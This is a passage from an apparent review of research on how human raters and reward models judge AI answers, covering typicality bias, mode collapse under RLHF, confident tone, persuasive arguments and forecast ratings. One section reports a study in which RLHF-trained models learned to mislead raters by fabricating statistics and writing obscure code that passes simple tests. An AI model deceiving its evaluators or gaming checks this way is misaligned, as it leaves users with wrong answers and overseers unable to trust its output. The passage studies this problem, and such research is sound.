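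Flamich and colleagues argue that no single score can describe both accuracy and naturalness, and a reward model gives only one. They also find that the two tend to improve together in weak systems and to conflict in systems near the limit of performance. If the same is true of language models, a preference for natural answers may do little harm at first and more as the models improve.

How much a realistic detail misleads depends on what the reader infers from it. The forecast of seven sunny days and three rainy ones is a good guide to the number of rainy days, but it misleads someone who cancels a picnic because it shows rain that day. Taking a realistic number literally can also mislead. In the bell-curve example, the real outcome averages 1.2 when a fully stretched prediction is 2, and only 0.72 when a random plausible outcome is 2.

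### Showing several possibilities

A reader who sees several random plausible outcomes can get both realism and accuracy. Each outcome looks real, and their average gets closer to the best prediction as the number of outcomes grows. In the bell-curve example, the average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.64 × (1 + 1/n), which is 1.28 for one outcome, 0.80 for four and 0.67 for twenty. For the storm, five maps with the rain in five different districts would show that heavy rain is coming and that nobody knows where it will fall.

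Ravuri and colleagues tested sets of 20 forecasts with a standard model of how forecasts help people make decisions, and the DeepMind model's sets had the highest economic value. But the forecasts in a set must vary as much as the real possibilities do, or readers will be too confident. An earlier version of the paper, *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), reported that the forecasts varied too little, which the researchers later corrected by adding more randomness.

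Collecting forecasts from different AI models is not a good substitute, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Garg and colleagues found that ten weather models shared about half of their error variance after one day and about 60% after five.

Alternatively, a probability map would give each of the five districts a 20% chance of heavy rain, which is what a resident of one district needs to know. But the same map would be correct if each district had an independent 20% chance. There would then be a 33% chance of no heavy rain anywhere and a 26% chance of heavy rain in two or more districts. An emergency service with one pump needs to know which situation it faces, and the map doesn't show that. The AI model that the meteorologists found bland had this weakness, because it predicted rain in each square separately. It did about as well as DeepMind's model on single squares but clearly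 worse on larger areas.

Users could also choose the balance between accuracy and realism. Freirich and colleagues prove that, for squared error, a suitably weighted average of the most accurate prediction and the best perfectly realistic one gives the lowest possible error at each level of realism. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, built a single image restoration model with a setting that adjusts the output from accurate but blurry to sharp but less faithful. They note that the ideal balance depends on the user. A rater choosing between two finished answers may not know what the user needs.

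A written forecast can serve both needs more easily than a picture. For the ten days of weather, it could say that each day has a 70% chance of sun, that about three days will probably be rainy, and that nobody can tell which. This gives the picnicker the odds for any one day and a farmer the likely total, without inventing dates for the rain. Raters who like definite forecasts might still prefer one that names the rainy days.

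## Whether preference data favours typical text

Most of the raters described so far judged predictions, pictures or weather maps. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a bias in ratings of AI-written text that could explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers. For example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same joke each time. Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse to typicality bias, a preference for typical text, in the raters whose judgments trained the model.

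### Why raters might like familiar text

Zhang and colleagues draw on four ideas from psychology. People come to like things they encounter often (the mere-exposure effect), and they judge things to be more likely when they come to mind easily (the availability heuristic). Text that is easy to process seems truer and better written. People are also less critical of information that fits what they already believe.

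Representativeness is not on this list, so evidence of typicality bias is not automatically evidence that raters reward resemblance to real outcomes.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for an answer has two main parts:

reward = true quality + α × log-probability of the answer under the base model

The base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not yet on instructions or ratings. It gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, so its log-probability serves as a measure of typicality. The number α is the weight that raters give to typicality, so if α is zero, only quality counts. The full formula also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

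### The estimate from HelpSteer

The main test uses *HelpSteer*, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built at Nvidia. About 200 contractors in the United States rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An Nvidia model had written four answers to each prompt, and the contractors rated each answer separately rather than choosing between them.

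Zhang and colleagues paired answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, which gave them 6,874 pairs. They tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. They calculated this measure by dividing the log-probability of the whole answer by its number of tokens (words or parts of words).

The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both had a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If one answer is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of having the higher helpfulness rating are 1.42 or 1.47 times as high, depending on the base model. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the more typical one would be rated higher about 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also analysed 28,283 pairs, including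 those with different correctness ratings, and adjusted for the difference. The estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

"Equal correctness" here means that two answers got the same human correctness rating on a five-point scale. Two answers rated 3 can still differ in accuracy. If the more typical one also tends to be slightly more accurate, raters may be choosing it for its accuracy, in which case the analysis overstates the bias towards typical text. If familiar wording raises the correctness rating itself, however, matching on that rating hides part of the bias.

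Clear writing is another possible explanation. The contractors rated coherence, meaning consistency and clarity of expression, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues do not adjust for them. The omission matters because Wang and colleagues measure coherence with a base model's perplexity, which is calculated from the same average log-probability. So α may partly measure a preference for clear writing, which most people would count as true quality.

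Length could matter too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that very short stories looked unpredictable when scored without the prompt, because the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict and a short text has few others to average them with. They fixed this by putting the prompt in front of each story, and also adjusted for length when they studied what AI judges prefer. Zhang and colleagues adjust for correctness but not for length.

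### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, including *HelpSteer2* (2024). For each of five base models, they counted how often the preferred answer was the one to which the model assigned the higher probability. If preference and probability were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer was more probable |
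|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 52–56% |
| *HelpSteer2* | People | 56–61% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 59–62% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lowest figure for the summaries, 51.6%, could be due to chance. The UltraFeedback result shows what GPT-4 favours and may not apply to people. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite research in which AI judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than human raters did.

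These pairs are not matched on correctness, so they can't separate the effect of typicality from that of quality. In *HelpSteer2*, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so the answer rated more helpful is usually also the one rated more correct. The 56–61% may therefore reflect only that correct answers tend to be more probable. The HelpSteer estimate remains the best evidence for the bias. It shows that helpfulness ratings are related to typicality among answers rated equally correct, but it does not establish how much of that relation comes from clarity and length.

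### From a small bias to a repeated answer

Training can turn a mild preference for typical text into a strong one. RLHF usually rewards high-scoring answers but also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the base model. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, and π₀(y) is the base model's, training maximizes the average of

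r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

over the trained model's answers. Here r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the pull towards the base model. At the best compromise, this expression has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, the model could do better by giving the first a little more often. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

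The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Now suppose that the reward includes the typicality term, α × log π₀(y). Dividing this by β and raising e to the result gives π₀(y)^(α/β), so

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is the base model's ratio raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the base model splits 60/40 between the two answers, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5^6.7, or about 15, which is a split of about 94/6. If α were zero, the split would stay at 60/40.

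However, the HelpSteer estimate does not justify putting 0.57 into this formula, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the estimate uses the average per token. HelpSteer answers average 497 characters, or very roughly 100 tokens. For a 100-token answer, the log-probability of the whole is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057. The power is then 1.057, and 60/40 becomes only 61/39. The two scales agree for single-token answers, but HelpSteer is a poor guide to how people rate such short answers because its own are much longer.

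A per-token bias can still greatly reduce variety. Suppose a base model tells puns 60% of the time and longer comic stories 40% of the time, with thousands of possible wordings for each, and the puns are more typical per token by one standard deviation (about 0.6, based on the reported odds). If the two kinds of joke are equally good, the puns' reward is higher by ln 1.42, or 0.35. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives 3.5, so training multiplies the odds of a pun by e^3.5, or about 33, which raises the share of puns from 60% to 98%.

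In this version, the result depends on how typical the wording of each kind of joke is, not on how often the base model told it. If the comic stories' wording were more typical by the same amount, the model would end up telling them 96% of the time. Both calculations also assume that the reward model learns the raters' bias exactly and that training reaches the best compromise, which real training may not do.

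### What the estimate leaves open

The main analysis compares answers with equal correctness ratings, so it cannot show that raters give up correctness for typicality. Raters could produce the same α if they always put the correct answer first and let familiar wording decide only between equally correct ones. The larger analysis includes pairs that differ in correctness, but Zhang and colleagues report only its weight on typicality. Without the weight on correctness, we can't work out how much familiar wording would make up for an error.

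The predicted effect on the trained model is also the reverse of probability matching. Suppose a model forecasts "sun" or "rain" each day, and forecasts "sun" 70% of the time because 70% of days are sunny. If raters consider the two forecasts equally good before the weather is known, raising the model's probabilities to the power of 6.7 would increase the share of "sun" to 99.7%. This is close to maximizing, so the forecasts would be right more often but as a set would look less like real weather.

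In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, a model simply asked to name a US state answers California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. Each answer is a good example of a state, but together they represent the fifty states badly. Similarly, a model could give everyone who asks the same mixed ten-day forecast. Each user would see a realistic forecast, and nobody comparing two answers would notice the repetition.

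### Other reasons why models repeat themselves

Training can reduce variety even if raters don't prefer typical text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the penalty for departing from the reference model has this effect even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the reference model recommends apples 80% of the time. If the penalty's weight, β, is 1, training multiplies the two odds, 7/3 and 4, to get 9.3. The trained model then recommends apples about 90% of the time, which is higher than both the 70% and the 80%.

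In experiments with Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model often strongly favoured one of two random answers, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect length is the cause, because an answer's probability generally falls exponentially as it gets longer. Their alternative training method applies probability matching to preferences, which means it aims to give each answer as often as people prefer it. This makes sense for matters of taste, but if 70% of raters chose the correct answer to a factual question, a model that matched them would be wrong 30% of the time.

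Small differences in reward can also cause mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that equal rewards leave the reference model's ratios unchanged, while a small gap in reward becomes an exponentially larger gap in probability. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.23 in favour of the likelier answer turns a 60/40 split into 94/6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who split 56 to 44 would produce such a gap, and so could a small error in the reward model. Mode collapse alone is therefore weak evidence of typicality bias. Stronger evidence would be a model settling on the more typical of two equally good answers, since random errors in the reward could favour either one.

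*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the pull towards the reference model only counteracts the collapse. This is compatible with what Xiao and colleagues found. Without the pull, the best strategy is always to give the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it. The pull prevents this, but it also makes the model favour answers that the reference model already favoured.

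### Where the variety disappears

If raters' preferences were the main cause, models should lose most of their variety when they train on preference data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using versions of Olmo 3, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second is direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The third rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The table shows each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

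| Version | Imitating examples | Preference pairs | Checkable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost the most diversity when they were trained to imitate examples. Other versions skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The Think version probably lost so much at the first stage because its examples came from only two other AI models. But those models had been through similar training, so some of the narrowing could have started with them. The Instruct version lost 23 points from training on preference pairs, but GPT models judged some of those pairs, so this loss is weak evidence about human raters.

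Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Most of the loss on the programming problems therefore came from giving fewer wrong answers.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar pattern in short stories by two families of models. They measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family. For one family, Zephyr, the stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less after preference training, so preference training made them no more predictable to the other family's base model. But it made them more predictable to Zephyr's own final model, so the result depends on which model is used to measure typicality.

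Two other studies suggest that models trained to imitate examples pick up whatever variety the examples have. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned models on example answers without preference data, and found that more examples led to less varied output. They attribute this to the narrow range of the examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on real people's answers to surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did in three of the models. With enough training, all four came close to the human rate.

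Skobelev and colleagues add that effects such as typicality bias would persist however much preference data developers collect. More data gives a more precise estimate of raters' preferences but doesn't change them. Typicality bias could therefore be a lasting cause of repetition, though the Olmo 3 results suggest that it isn't usually the main one.

### When typical text is likelier to be true

A preference for typical text improves accuracy when errors are scattered but reduces it when many people make the same mistake. Errors are often scattered because there is one right answer and many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, a mild version of the sharpening described above, raises the share of right answers to 73%. But if all the errors are the same misconception,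 with a probability of 60%, the same calculation lowers the share of right answers to 31%.

High accuracy and low variety can go together. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the final Think model on 93%, while the Think model's 16 answers to a problem barely varied. But the Think model had trained on checkable answers, so its gain in accuracy can't be credited to a preference for typical text.

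Probability is a less reliable guide among less common answers. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models rank possible next tokens and found that, below the top few, tokens leading to acceptable text are mixed with tokens leading to nonsense. An AI judge assessed acceptability by grammar and meaning, so the study didn't directly test whether the text was true. The paper also reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The model assigns that answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, though it is no more correct than they are.

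For forecasts, typical text can at best reflect how often events have happened before. "Mostly sunny" is a common bulletin in places where sun is common, so a rater who prefers it will often favour the likelier forecast. But typical wording doesn't reflect this morning's barometer reading unless the reading is in the base model's prompt.

The per-token measure can also favour detail that makes a forecast less likely to come true. Suppose a forecast has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, for a total of −20. A forecaster then adds a plausible cause in 10 more tokens, which average −1 because they follow naturally. The total falls to −30, so the longer text is less probable. The forecast is also less likely to come true, because the cause has to be right as well. But the average rises to −1.5, so the longer forecast counts as more typical. A rater who likes text with a high average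 would prefer it, just as most students thought that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

### A dataset that could separate the two

Testing whether raters prefer typical answers to correct ones requires pairs in which the two conflict. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) pairs an image that fits a description with a more stereotypical image that doesn't. Six people compared the images in 900 such pairs, and most of them agreed with one another moderately or substantially. But they were told to judge only how well each image matched the description. Raters of AI answers usually decide which answer is better overall, so familiar wording could influence them more.

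A similar dataset for text would have four answers to each question: one correct and one incorrect in familiar wording, and one of each in unusual wording. Checked facts or known odds, rather than ratings, would determine which answers were correct. All four answers would be equally long and clear, and raters would compare them two at a time without being told which were correct.

Suppose raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time when both answers have familiar wording, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.1 in log-odds. If they choose it only 60% of the time when the incorrect answer has the more familiar wording, the gap falls to 0.4. Familiar wording would then have cancelled almost two thirds of the advantage of being correct. If they chose the correct answer less than half the time, they would prefer the wrong one, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn the same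 preference.

The ten-day weather forecast could be used to test whether raters respond to familiar wording or to resemblance to real weather. Raters would learn that each day has a 70% chance of sun and that the user needs to know which days will be sunny. They would then compare the all-sun forecast with the mixed one, with each appearing in both a familiar and an unusual wording. Resemblance would be the better explanation if they chose the mixed forecast regardless of wording, and typicality bias would be the better one if they chose whichever forecast had the familiar wording.

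## Whether raters mark wrong answers up when they look right

Raters often approve wrong answers, and they approve more of them when the answers sound confident or come with a good argument. Researchers can measure this when they know which answers are right, as they do for reading questions, programs and past forecasts. But most of their experiments changed an answer's tone, length or supporting argument rather than how closely it resembled a real outcome.

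### Confidence is not resemblance

In the ten-day weather example, a forecaster could sound sure or unsure about either the all-sun forecast or the mixed one.

| Forecast | Sounds confident | Resembles a real ten-day spell | Days right, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sun every day." | Yes | No | 7.0 |
| "Sun, except on days 3, 6 and 10." | Yes | Yes | 5.8 |
| "Perhaps sun every day, but it's hard to say." | No | No | 7.0 |
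| "Perhaps sun, except on days 3, 6 and 10, but it's hard to say." | No | Yes | 5.8 |

Raters who like confidence will choose either confident forecast over either hesitant one, while raters who like resemblance will choose a mixed forecast regardless of tone. Liking confidence can help accuracy, for example by leading a rater to choose the confident all-sun forecast over the hesitant mixed one. If a rater chooses the confident mixed forecast over the hesitant all-sun one, we can't tell whether tone or resemblance decided it.

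A rater could reject an accurate forecast of a 70% chance of sun each day because it doesn't look like an actual outcome or because it sounds hedged.

Length, polish and agreement with the rater can vary separately too. A forecaster can add a paragraph about weather fronts to either forecast, or put the rainy days in bold. A rater who has planned a barbecue for day 3 may prefer the all-sun forecast because they hope for sun.

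### A confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters miss more mistakes in confident answers. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The models had hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers to estimate the true error rates.

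| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers found a factual error in | Researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while the crowd workers found them in less than a third as many. The sample covered five kinds of instruction, or about 60 answers each, so the differences among the researchers' own figures could be due to chance, but the gap of 22 percentage points between researchers and crowd workers on assertive answers is too large to be. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

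The crowd workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error.

A different group rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

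These results show that a confident tone can keep raters who have little time from noticing errors. The instructions changed the tone of the answers, not whether they resembled real outcomes, so the results aren't evidence about representativeness.

### Training a model to win approval

A model trained on raters' judgments might learn to make errors that the raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading questions and programming problems.

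For each reading question, a model chose between two answers about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

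Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from ordinary users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. Students in a pilot study had similarly relied on a few simple tests.

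The table shows how often people approved wrong answers and how often their judgments were wrong overall, before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

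The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved more of them. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't being lazy.

The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often.

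Both models were small and far weaker than today's, so the exact rates may not apply now. The reading results show persuasion, since people were responding to arguments. The programs looked like working ones, but people had run them on a few tests, so their mistake was incomplete checking rather than judging by resemblance.

### Arguments that make an answer seem plausible

An argument can make a wrong answer seem more likely even if it adds no new facts. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each question, people rated the right answer and one wrong answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw each answer either alone or with arguments that GPT-4o had written for or against it.

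| | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for it | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

A supporting argument raised ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point. It lowered ratings of right answers, perhaps because people start to doubt something obvious when they see someone argue for it. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank by more than 40% on both tests, though right answers were still rated higher. One-sided arguments could remove the gap. On the social questions, wrong answers averaged 2.81 with an argument for them, while right answers averaged 2.72 with an argument against them.

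This study comes closest of these to testing representativeness. The arguments worked by describing circumstances in which an answer would fit. For example, a dropped glass will probably break, but it might well bounce if it landed on a trampoline. In the conjunction fallacy, adding a cause can make an outcome seem more likely in the same way. However, people rated answers to everyday questions rather than forecasts, and the arguments may also have persuaded them just by sounding competent.

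Wrong answers can be more convincing than right ones even without an argument. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people saw an AI's answers with no explanation or sources. They agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study, and they don't expect the result to hold in general. Many participants probably already believed the wrong answer the AI gave. Raters could also favor a forecast because it fits a common but mistaken expectation.

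*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI advisers could persuade people of false answers when researchers assigned the advisers to argue for them. The experiment did not separate answers that resembled a real outcome from those that did not, so it is evidence only about persuasion.

### Length, format and detail

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which people trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

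In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 people to judge an AI's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of how often people accepted each kind of answer.

| Length of the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
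|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

Raters could tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when the answers were of medium length, but hardly at all when they were short. But there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, so this difference may come from the particular questions. The clearer result is that raters often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning just above it.

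The answers raters prefer also tend to be longer and more formatted. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that studied typicality bias, analysed 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in *From Lists to Emojis*. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. But nobody checked which answers were correct, and longer answers with lists may simply be more useful.

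Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of format by making pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, but only AI systems judged them. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. In an example from the 2024 version of *From Lists to Emojis*, the answer "Arts & Culture" in bold beat the same words in plain type. We don't know whether people would have made the same choice.

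Even a slight preference for a format in raters' choices could matter, because reward models pick up such patterns easily. Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured lists to a dataset that had none. With these pairs making up only 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Reward models' preferences can also differ from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgments and found that the models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. A trained model's use of jargon may therefore not reflect its raters' preferences.

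There is less evidence on specific detail. Some readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, named numbers and specific results as signs of quality. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators of AI answers who relied on length, the number of references and apparent completeness, and sometimes missed errors as a result. The rater who believed the invented statistics about academic journals made a similar mistake. But none of these studies tested whether adding a specific detail to a prediction makes people think it more accurate, which we would need to know to apply the conjunction fallacy to AI forecasts.

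### Ratings of forecasts and what happened later

Forecasting tournaments offer a better test, because researchers can compare people's ratings with the outcomes. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used data from a tournament on world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. In its last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of explanations that other people had written for their forecasts, using a five-point scale based on a checklist of good reasoning. The raters had made forecasts on the same questions, but they did not see the probabilities that went with the explanations.

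The data covered 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each. Karvetski and colleagues measured a forecast's accuracy by comparing its squared error with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it. The correlation between accuracy and the average rating was 0.07. If accuracy and average rating both followed bell curves, the higher-rated of two explanations would belong to the more accurate forecast only about 52% of the time.

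Luck keeps any correlation of this kind low, since a good forecast can turn out wrong. Even forecasters' accuracy in the previous season had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts. Averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations each, the correlation between average rating and overall accuracy was 0.40. The raters could therefore recognise good forecasters to some extent, but their rating of a single explanation was a weak guide to the accuracy of that forecast.

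Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, but length had almost no relationship with accuracy. The square root of an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating and −0.03 with accuracy. Raters also liked explanations based on facts, which tended to come with better forecasts, but they gave this quality too much weight. Factual detail in the evidence for a forecast can therefore be a good sign, but adding detail to the prediction itself makes it less likely to come true.

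Karvetski and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning. When they considered all the patterns together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but it had almost no influence on people's ratings. In Hosking's results, by contrast, an assertive tone went with higher ratings. The comparison between the raters and GPT-4o isn't quite fair, because only GPT-4o saw the probabilities. If a forecaster calmly explained a forecast of 99%, the raters may not have noticed the extreme confidence.

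Raters did better in a later experiment, in which people rated how helpful explanations were for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 explanations, the correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.19, slightly higher than the 0.16 for a score based on GPT-4o's analysis. So a low correlation in one tournament doesn't mean that people can never judge explanations of forecasts.

People wrote all of these explanations, so the results may not carry over to AI-written ones. It takes a person some effort to write a long explanation with factual detail, but a language model can produce one whether or not its forecast is good. The tournament results also can't show that raters reward forecasts for resembling real outcomes, because the raters never saw the forecasts.

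### Raters who contradict themselves

Sometimes a rating has little to do with the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person gave identical replies to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a set of ratings of how harmful requests were, people scored two wordings of the same request more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

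The less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of requests. But these requests have no known correct rating, so we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better. The study is about noise in the ratings and isn't evidence about representativeness or persuasion.

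Purely random inconsistency weakens a preference without reversing it. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer the mixed weather forecast to the all-sun one, which gives a score gap of 1.1. If a fifth of the choices become random, the share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. A reward model would still score the mixed forecast higher, but by less. In the harm ratings, the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, so collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove their influence.

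### When raters do recognise correct answers

Raters judge answers much better when the errors are easy to see. When Hosking and colleagues replaced one answer in a pair with an answer to a different question, raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. Raters' agreement about which answers were refusals was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement about factual errors, which take more work to check, was 0.64.

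People can also agree closely about facts. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), two computer science students judged 100 AI answers, many of them to questions with false premises. Their judgments of accuracy agreed almost perfectly with an AI judge's (0.936 on a similar scale). However, the researchers had first dropped the answers the students disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

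More time helps too. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen's reading questions. People could therefore answer the questions, even though raters with three minutes got more than 40% of them wrong.

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. When Wen's students judged programs, their judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with one another's and 0.59 with whether a program passed its two simplest tests, but only 0.49 with whether it was correct.

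Experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. The tournament raters were forecasters themselves and used the same checklist, but their agreement score was only 0.24. They were rating how useful an explanation was, which is harder to settle than whether a fact is true.

Raters can't know in advance whether a forecast will come true, however much time or expertise they have, but they can often check how likely it is. Someone comparing the two ten-day forecasts can look up how often it rains at that time of year and tell from that alone which one will probably get more days right.

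## Changing what raters see and what they are asked

Raters who know which forecast is more likely to be right may still choose another because it seems more realistic, and asking them a different question could get them to use what they know. Other raters need more information to tell which forecast is more likely. But Lambert notes that researchers have not closely studied how small interface changes affect the way people use a model. Most of the measured effects come from games, shopping and fact-checking, not from ratings of AI forecasts.

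### Asking which answer is more likely to be correct

Rating instructions often treat correctness as one of several reasons to call an answer better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, tells raters to mark an answer "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. Raters can give the same mark for a major difference in readability and formatting, so the mark doesn't show which reason they had.

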